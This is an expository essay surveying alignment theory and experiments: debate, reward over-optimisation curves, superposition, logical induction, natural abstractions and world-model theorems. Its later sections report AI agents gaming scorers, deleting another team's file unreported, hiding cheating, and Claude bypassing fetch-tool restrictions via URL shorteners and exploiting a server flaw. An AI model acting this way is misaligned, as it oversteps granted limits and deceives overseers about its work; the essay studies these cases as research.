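Debate research now resembles Shannon's theory in two ways. It specifies precisely which questions an ideal judge could settle, and its theorists defined a quantity, ρ, in response to a concrete failure. But that failure appeared in trials with people, not in a deployed system. Barnes and Christiano ran those trials to test an existing theory, whereas telephone lines were noisy long before anyone had a theory of communication.

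The theory is also weakest on the judge's mistakes, which caused the most trouble in the experiments. The prover-estimator theorem assumes that the person's answer in the last round is correct, but judges in the experiments were misled by long answers, capital letters and comments written in the judge's name. Telephone engineers had a law of noise, but nobody has a comparable law for the mistakes of a judge whom a trained debater is trying to mislead. Nor has anyone measured ρ for the arguments that real systems make, so a developer can't yet use the theorem to decide whether a task is suitable for debate.

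Theorists have started to address the first of these gaps. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis showing that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and suggesting diverse juries as a remedy. Developers already use a method related to debate in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

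## Have measurements on trained models led to general theory?

Research on debate began with a theorem, and experiments came later. Johnson measured electrical noise before Nyquist derived the law for it, and alignment researchers have also tried to work from measurements to theory. They measured how the quality of a model's answers falls when optimisation pushes its score too high, and they found single neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, that respond to unrelated things. Both findings led to theories, but none as general as Nyquist's law.

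### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a model's answers at every stage, and collecting enough human judgements for this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

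One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a request and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means harder optimisation. The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the new probabilities of the answers and the original ones:

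D = Σ p log(p/q),

where q is an answer's original probability and p is its new one. Logarithms to base 2 give the divergence in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. For example, a coin that lands tails one time in ten has a divergence of 0.531 bits from a fair coin. This is how many digits per toss a sender wastes by using the best code for a fair coin, which takes 1 digit, instead of the best code for the loaded one, which takes 0.469.

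For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

D = log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

The formula comes from ranking every answer the model might write from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best). A single answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers is n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single answer to have a rank near u, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. For 16 answers, that is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the square root of the divergence, d, which is 1.35 here.

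They found that the gold score follows the curve

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Choosing among 16 answers then raises the gold score by 0.90, and the peak is a gain of 1.00 at d = 2, or about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers the gain is down to 0.66, even though the proxy score is higher than ever.

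Gao and colleagues found this curve by trying different formulas on results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers, and the curve predicted the result well. For reinforcement learning they needed a different formula, R = d(a − b log d), which they acknowledged probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores, reports that the same formula also fits training methods without a separate reward model.

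The curve's constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for other sizes. They also considered dividing reinforcement learning into k stages and training a new reward model on fresh judgements for each one. They calculated that this would add b d log k to the final gold score if a and b stayed the same throughout, but they did not test this prediction.

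Even so, the result is a fitted curve and not a law like Nyquist's. Boltzmann's constant is the same for every conductor, but a and b have to be refitted for each kind of proxy and each method of optimisation. Fitting them requires gold scores, which a developer outside the experiment doesn't have. The quantity d also doesn't measure the same thing for every method. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and a model can move far from its original behaviour in ways that don't affect its score.

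### Why the gold score falls

People often explain over-optimisation by Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the simplest version, the proxy score is true quality plus an unrelated error. If quality and error both follow bell curves of the same width, an answer with a proxy score 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. Gao and colleagues proved a general form of this result. It explains why quality improves less than the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls, because under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a better answer on average.

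They attributed most of the fall to proxies scoring answers unlike those in their training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers that are much too long. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't establish it.

Rare, very large errors can also produce a peak. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the scorer is perfect, except that it gives one answer in 1,000 an enormous random bonus unrelated to quality. The table shows the average gain in quality from best-of-n sampling, in standard deviations.

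| Answers (n) | d | Gain with a perfect scorer | Gain with the flawed scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.85 | 0.00 |

A set of 16 answers includes one with a bonus only 1.6% of the time. A set of 10,000 almost always does, and the developer then chooses an answer that is no better than average. The gain over an average answer never drops below zero here, whereas the fitted curve eventually does. For the chosen answers to be worse than average, the scorer's errors have to favour bad answers. But both curves rise and then fall, so a peak in the data could come from either kind of error.

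The size of rare errors also determines whether a common safeguard is reliable. Developers often penalise divergence from the original model during training. Suppose training raises the probability of one strange kind of answer from one in a trillion to one in a thousand and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The divergence is only about 0.02 nats, far less than from choosing the best of 16 answers. If the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, a one-in-a-trillion error is about 7 times the typical size, so the average score rises by only 0.007 times that size. But suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve. If the chance of an error larger than z falls only as 1/z², a one-in-a-trillion error is a million units, and the average score rises by 1,000 units. Quality barely changes, though, because 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as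 before.

Still rarer answers would give a higher score for even less divergence. So with errors like these, the score can rise without limit while quality stays the same, however tightly divergence is limited, unless all change is forbidden. This theorem only establishes what the safeguard can't rule out. A training run that samples a few million answers would be very unlikely to come across a one-in-a-trillion answer to reinforce. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

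### What theorists have proved

The best-of-n formula is exact only if no two answers tie. Suppose a model can give only two answers, each half the time. Best-of-16 sampling then gives the better one almost always, for a divergence of 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. In general the formula is an upper limit, because the chosen answer is determined by its rank and, by the data-processing inequality, moving from ranks to answers can't increase the divergence. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, which hardly ever repeat.

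There is also a theorem about the rising part of the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They show that with a divergence of K nats, the average gain in quality is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

This explains why the gain starts out proportional to d, the square root of the divergence. For the best of 16 answers, the gain can be at most 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect scorer achieves 1.77, so no other method with the same divergence could do much better.

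Aouad and colleagues then ask how much the number of human judgements matters. A developer with M comparisons has seen at most 2M answers and knows nothing about the others, so the best strategy can't beat picking the best of the answers in the comparisons. Only a share p of these are relevant to any particular request. The complete limit is

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

They also prove that some set of comparisons and some proxy come within a constant factor of this limit, so the result has the same two parts as Shannon's coding theorem.

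Because of the logarithm, collecting more judgements raises the limit slowly. Even if every answer were relevant to every request, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2, a gain of 37% for 500 times as much data. A developer should also let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since further divergence can't help.

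To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured the peak gold score for different amounts of data (M) and compared four formulas. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, log M for 99.0%, √M for 80.3% and M for 57.1%. The returns from more data clearly diminish very fast, but these results do little to show that the square root belongs in the formula. When the judgements contained random errors, plain log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies.

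However, the theorem doesn't explain over-optimisation. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of quality from the available data, so optimising it harder never makes the answers worse on average, and the gain levels off. In practice, the gold score falls because real reward models aren't ideal estimates. The proof also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, even when two answers differ only by a comma.

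Other results cover a wider range of rewards but aren't quantitative. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, optimising a proxy can backfire unless the proxy ranks all possible behaviours exactly as the true reward does. They also cite Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who showed in 2026 that, in one model of an agent choosing among many outcomes, the result is very likely to be catastrophic. So theorists have proved that over-optimisation is hard to rule out and have shown how much a developer could gain without it, but they haven't derived the curve that Gao and colleagues measured.

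### Cheating by agents in 2026

An agent that cheats also gets a high score without doing what its users want. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

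The table lists some of the rates. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), InternetUA's news report on the tracker.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
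| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Nobody could have calculated these rates from the theory of over-optimisation. The curve requires values of a, b and d, which nobody has published for these models. Even with those values, it would give the average quality of the answers, not how often the models cheat. The same fall in the average could come from many slightly worse answers or a few disastrous ones.

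The rates also depend on things that aren't in the formula. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from its tests that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. These were the same trained models, so training can't explain the difference. Four of the models cheated more when told not to, and the cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test equipment.

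The definition of cheating can also change the result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's Astra received a prompt to play chess as a test of its ability, and it secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required Astra to rely on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five games. Five games are very few, but the change is too large to ignore. Researchers who test a model have to consider whether it understood the prompt as they meant it, a problem telephone engineers didn't have when they measured noise on a wire.

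Gao and colleagues had warned that their curve might fail once models could deliberately manipulate the measure. Their own models couldn't, but some models in the AISI tests attacked the system hosting the test or searched the test software for answers. Asking the models about this was unreliable, because AISI found that they didn't consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

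### More concepts than neurons

Cheating would be easier to detect if researchers could read a model's internal workings. A neuron weights its inputs, adds them up, and produces a number called its activation. Researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing, but many seemed not to. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

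The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts. Each concept is a pattern of activation across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns. This overlap causes confusion when several concepts are present at once, but most concepts are absent from any one picture or sentence.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used a toy model to show how a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. The small network takes a list of numbers, each giving the strength of one concept, compresses it into a shorter list, and then rebuilds the original. Suppose there are five concepts and room for only two numbers. If the concepts often occur together, training keeps the two most important and drops the other three. If they are rare, training keeps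 all five as directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

When one concept is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. The network subtracts a little from each reading and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves only the right concept. This can fail when two concepts are present at once. If they aren't neighbours, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is set to zero, while the concept between them has a reading of 0.62 and wrongly appears to be present.

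This trade-off is still worthwhile if concepts are rare. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 2.3% of cases. A network that stored just two of the five would miss at least one concept that was present in 14% of cases.

The toy model is closely related to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than its length seems to require. Mathematicians proved in the 2000s that a list of N numbers, only k of them nonzero, can be reconstructed from a number of suitable measurements proportional to k log(N/k). With a million possible concepts and ten present at a time, k log(N/k) is about 115, so a few hundred measurements should be enough. The idea that a network can store far more concepts than it has neurons is therefore mathematically sound. But the usual reconstruction methods involve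 a long search, while the next layer of a network can only compute a weighted sum and apply a cut-off. The theorem also does not show that training makes real networks store concepts this way.

Many researchers assumed that it does. They stopped studying neurons directly and trained additional models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate a network's activations into a longer list of cleaner features.

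### The case against superposition

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake, though Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Part of it concerns the original evidence. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a group of neurons in Inception v1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its information across unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this as the standard example of superposition, assuming that later neurons recombined the car information. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this, and knows of no other published example.

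Cammarata also retrained the network with later design improvements, without changing its size or training data. In the last layer, 99 to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Over a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds. Superposition implies that a smaller network should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

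Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons that seem to mix several ideas often turn out to have grown from a single one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on the cutoff for counting weak activations and on what qualifies as a single job.

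Several studies have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders. In a companion to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also found some neurons that mix unrelated things.

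In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where much of the research on superposition had taken place. One neuron responds to a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and to one about a Gospel, John's. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

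Other evidence is less favourable. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept also respond to other concepts, usually at different strengths. That may be compatible with Cammarata's view, which gives most weight to strong activations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or part of one), but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. These figures show how many neurons a researcher would have to read, but not whether each neuron has one job. inneratom-ai plans to publish a study that would test this by having people or models label the neurons.

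Some superposition would remain even if every neuron were clean. In a language model, every neuron adds to a list of numbers that the layers pass along, and the network has many more neurons than the list has entries. The neurons' contributions therefore can't all be perpendicular, and at least some must overlap, as the five concepts do in the toy model. The mathematics of the toy model may still describe the list, even if it was the wrong explanation for the cat-and-car neuron.

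Researchers had a persuasive explanation of superposition and a sound theorem about storage before anyone had carefully checked whether trained neurons behave that way, and no curve predicts how much mixing to expect in a network of a given size. The reverse happened with over-optimisation, where researchers have a curve that predicted new results but no theorem from which to derive it.

Neurons can be useful without such a theory. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

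## Should a theory of agency start from real AI systems or from first principles?

Researchers found over-optimisation and the cat-and-car neuron by examining trained models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had started years earlier from first principles. Its researchers asked how an ideal agent would reason and choose, when nobody had yet built an agent capable enough to worry about. They defended this approach with analogies, including Shannon's work on chess.

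### Chess on an unlimited computer

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, explained that its researchers chose problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter with the single goal of making the universe contain as much diamond as possible. The computer could run any program, however slow, but Soares argued that nobody knew which program to run.

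Some problems become easy with that much computing power. Suppose an indestructible box outputs questions and scores the answers. A program could consider every possible explanation of how the box works, discard those that don't fit the scores so far, and give the answer that the simplest remaining ones predict will score best. It can do this without interpreting the explanations. A program that makes diamonds, however, has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count those bonded to four others. It must still do this correctly after it discovers that atoms are made of smaller particles. Scoring the program on its diamonds wouldn't solve the problem, because the highest-scoring plan might be to tamper with the scorer, which was impossible with the indestructible box.

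Soares didn't think testing could replace this kind of understanding. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the circuits instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed this.

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess machine must be a hoax. He was right about that machine, which had a man inside. But he also thought that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and no chess move does. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) showed how a machine could play. In principle, it can work backwards from finished games. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if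 every move leaves the opponent in a won one. Otherwise it is a draw. *Unbounded analysis* points out that this search is finite, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

No real computer could complete the search. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a game of 40 moves by each side has about 10¹¹⁸ possible lines of play. In the same paper, Shannon went on to describe methods that look only a few moves ahead, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion nearly half a century later. Soares argues that a programmer who couldn't describe the perfect player, even with no limit on computing power, wasn't ready to write a practical one.

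In the chess paper, theory did come before practice. Nobody at Bell Labs needed a chess machine, and Shannon wrote that the question was "perhaps of no practical importance". But chess already had complete rules and a definition of winning, so Shannon had to work out only how to play well. The diamond problem is hard largely because nobody can write down the equivalent definition. Soares's other precedents fit better. Turing and Church defined computation before there were computers, and Kolmogorov gave probability theory the foundations it had lacked for centuries. Still, these are all successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

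### A cannonball that never lands

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft and simple rockets but no calculus or law of gravity. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the rocket at it and steering. Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball around a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it never hits the ground.

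In our world, a short calculation gives the answer. A ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second, and over 7.9 kilometres the Earth's surface curves 4.9 metres below a straight line. A ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres a second therefore falls as fast as the ground curves away, and it circles the Earth in 84 minutes. Beth doesn't expect anyone to travel by cannon, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve her problem, because anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find it easy.

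Alfonso's best objection is that pilots can correct their course as they go. Beth replies that steering fins may stop working high up, and they would, because there is no air there. Similarly, today's methods for correcting AI systems may depend on conditions that disappear as the systems become more capable. Beth also thinks a rocket might work in practice if people can reason rigorously about why it should work in principle, and that otherwise it has almost no chance.

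The dialogue is persuasive partly because its readers know that Newton's laws exist and are simple. Nobody knows whether agency has laws like that. Newton also had a lot of data. Kepler had derived the shapes of the planets' orbits from decades of observations, and Galileo had timed balls rolling down slopes. A later essay, *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, considers how far the mathematics and science of 1400 were from reaching the Moon. It concludes that when people don't know what they are missing, theory and engineering are both reasonable to work on.

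### A market in mathematical statements

One of Beth's puzzles stands for the problem of how to be sensibly uncertain about mathematics, on which MIRI did make progress. Probability theory explains how to learn from a coin toss, but it assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence of what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly put the probability at 10%.

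Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day a slow process publishes a few more theorems, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. The market is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

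This one condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose the market gives a 60% probability to a program's output being 0 and 60% to its being 1. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1, a sure profit of at least 20 cents. If the market made the same mistake about new programs forever, the trader's profit would have no limit, so the market must eventually stop making it, even for programs that take too long to run. If the market kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for digit after digit, a trader could gain about 5 cents a share by selling. The price has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

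To show that such a market is possible, Garrabrant and colleagues look for prices at which nobody wants to trade. Suppose a trader buys below 30 cents and sells above it, in smaller amounts the closer the price is to 30. At 30 cents this trader does nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues require every order to change smoothly with the price in this way, because a trader who buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 or above would trade at every price. They then merge the traders into one "supertrader", which takes in more of them each day, and set prices at which it makes no trades.

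"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and that it comes to know its own beliefs and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. These results are the case for the definition of a logical inductor, much as Shannon thought the case for his definition of entropy rested on what he could prove with it.

But the results are much harder to use than Shannon's. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so a market can satisfy it and still lose a million dollars to a trader, or misjudge every statement anyone cares about for a billion days. Shannon's argument gives a failure rate for a block of 10,000 digits, while Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how soon their market improves. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that it doesn't make decisions. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld,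 Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the idea to agents that have to choose between options. Otherwise theorists have mainly used it as a model of good reasoning with limited time, and it has had no visible effect on how developers train or oversee frontier systems.

### Natural abstractions

MIRI has largely abandoned its programme. In 2020 it said its main newer line of research, most of it unpublished, had largely failed. In 2024 it turned mainly to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of more powerful AI, and its team on the theory of agents left.

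Others continue the work in smaller groups. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies whether an AI system's picture of the world will contain the concepts people use, a question close to Soares's diamond problem. His natural abstractions hypothesis is that it often will, because the world's structure makes certain summaries of it useful to any learner.

Wentworth and David Lorell state conditions for this in terms of Shannon's quantities. Suppose a drawer contains two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that does so 70% of the time. Someone picks a coin and tosses it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two sets of results and Λ the kind of coin. Then

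I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0, and H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are almost 0.

The first condition means that once the kind of coin is known, the morning's results don't help predict the afternoon's. The other conditions mean that either set of results is enough to identify the kind of coin.

Now suppose another learner describes the same tosses with a different concept, M, which also accounts for everything the morning and afternoon sets have in common. The two sets are then independent given M. Since each set determines Λ, Λ must be independent of itself given M, which is possible only if M determines Λ. M therefore contains all the information in Λ, and possibly more. If M also meets all the conditions that Λ does, the two concepts are equivalent.

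Wentworth and Lorell also have versions of the theorem for conditions that hold only approximately. The theorem assumes that both learners expect the same observations, and it doesn't show that the concepts people care about meet its conditions. The kind of coin leaves clear traces in any thousand tosses, but it is much less obvious that fairness or consent leaves such traces in every situation that involves it.

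### What a capable agent must know

Another approach is to assume nothing about how an agent reasons and work out what it must know to do well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent capable of many long tasks must have learned how its environment works. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken. People also use the term for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

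They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

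√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if the probability is 0.3 and an agent is at least 80% as successful as the best possible one on goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.072.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of a robot's pushes. An examiner asks the robot either to press a left button and then have the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or to press a right button and then have it open more than 30 times. The robot can't influence the door, so it can only choose the likelier option, which is the left one, with a chance of 55%. The examiner repeats the request with other numbers in place of 30. An ideal robot presses the right button for every number up to 29 and the left one from 30 upwards, so the examiner concludes that the door opens about 30 times in 100. If δ is 0.2, the robot may choose the worse option only when the two chances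 are close, which here means at 29 and 30, so the estimate is still within one percentage point.

Even an unreliable agent needs accurate knowledge if its tasks are long enough. If an agent's success rate is only a tenth of the best possible, but on goals of depth 10,001, the error for the same probability is at most 0.021. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such knowledge. Its choice between two doors may show which is more likely to open, but it would make the same choice whether the chances were 1% and 2% or 98% and 99%.

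Richens and colleagues had assumed an agent that never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also covers agents that see only part of their world. Cifuentes works at Dovetail Research with funding from the British agency ARIA. Suppose an agent that can act at random has a 90% chance of success with the left button and a 10% chance with the right, and δ is 0.2. It has to succeed at least 72% of the time, so it must press the left button at least 77.5% of the time, and an examiner who repeats the request will notice that it favors the left. The proof for random agents requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two buttons always does at least half as well as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the door.

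Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the examiner still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem is less surprising than its title, since an agent that reliably picks the better of two bets obviously has some information about the odds. The theorem is useful because it shows how accurate that information must be. It doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. The examiner also needs a list of every state and action, which nobody has for an agent that works on the open web.

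### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In these theorems the examiner chooses the agent's goals. Overseers have a harder problem, because they don't know what goals a system has, or whether it has any. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict what it does. The paper measures how much attributing goals improves the predictions.

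In their example, a mouse stands between two places where a piece of cheese might be and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. For each possible rate of success, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the model assumes nothing except a goal and a level of skill. The best model here predicts a move towards the cheese with a probability of 80%. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

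0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½ = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The other mouse scores 0.28 bits, which is also the capacity of a line that flips one digit in five. The two figures match because someone who sees only that mouse's moves learns 0.28 bits from each move about where the cheese is.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that random behaviour and systems that can't affect the goal in question both score zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores the full 0.69, because its failure isn't random. They mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

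The score depends on which goal the researcher has in mind. A mouse that always goes left scores zero if the goal is finding cheese and 0.69 if the goal is being on the left. When researchers don't know the goal, they can search a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. But if the set includes every conceivable goal, any perfectly regular behaviour gets the top score, so a thermostat would count as fully goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this objection.

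In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tested language models on a different measure, how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue its goal. They estimated these abilities from small parts of a task, then compared the model's performance on the whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. Most of the models fell short, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference. By late 2026, developers were also reporting the opposite problem, in which agents pursued a task further than they should.

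### An agent that works around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, the program it uses to read web pages. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

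In the simplest case, the tool refuses an address and a URL shortener supplies another that leads to the same page. Logical induction doesn't cover what the agent should do then, because it concerns beliefs about mathematics. The work on natural abstractions is relevant to whether the agent has people's concept of a restriction, but an agent can understand that an action is harmful and take it anyway. In a September assessment of earlier and more serious incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger hints that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that it was now more likely to do real harm, but it attacked anyway.

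The world-model theorem suggests that a capable agent will know about the workaround, since it can't do long tasks on the web without knowing roughly what its requests lead to. However, stopping counts as failure under the theorem's definition of competence. If the workaround is the only way to get the page and succeeds 90% of the time, an agent that stops has no chance, so its δ is 1. Someone could put the restriction into the goal, but goals in the theorem are made up of things to achieve now, next or eventually. There is no "never", so the examiner has to exclude a forbidden action separately at every step. This works only for actions that somebody thought to list, and the designer of a fetch tool may well not think of URL shorteners.

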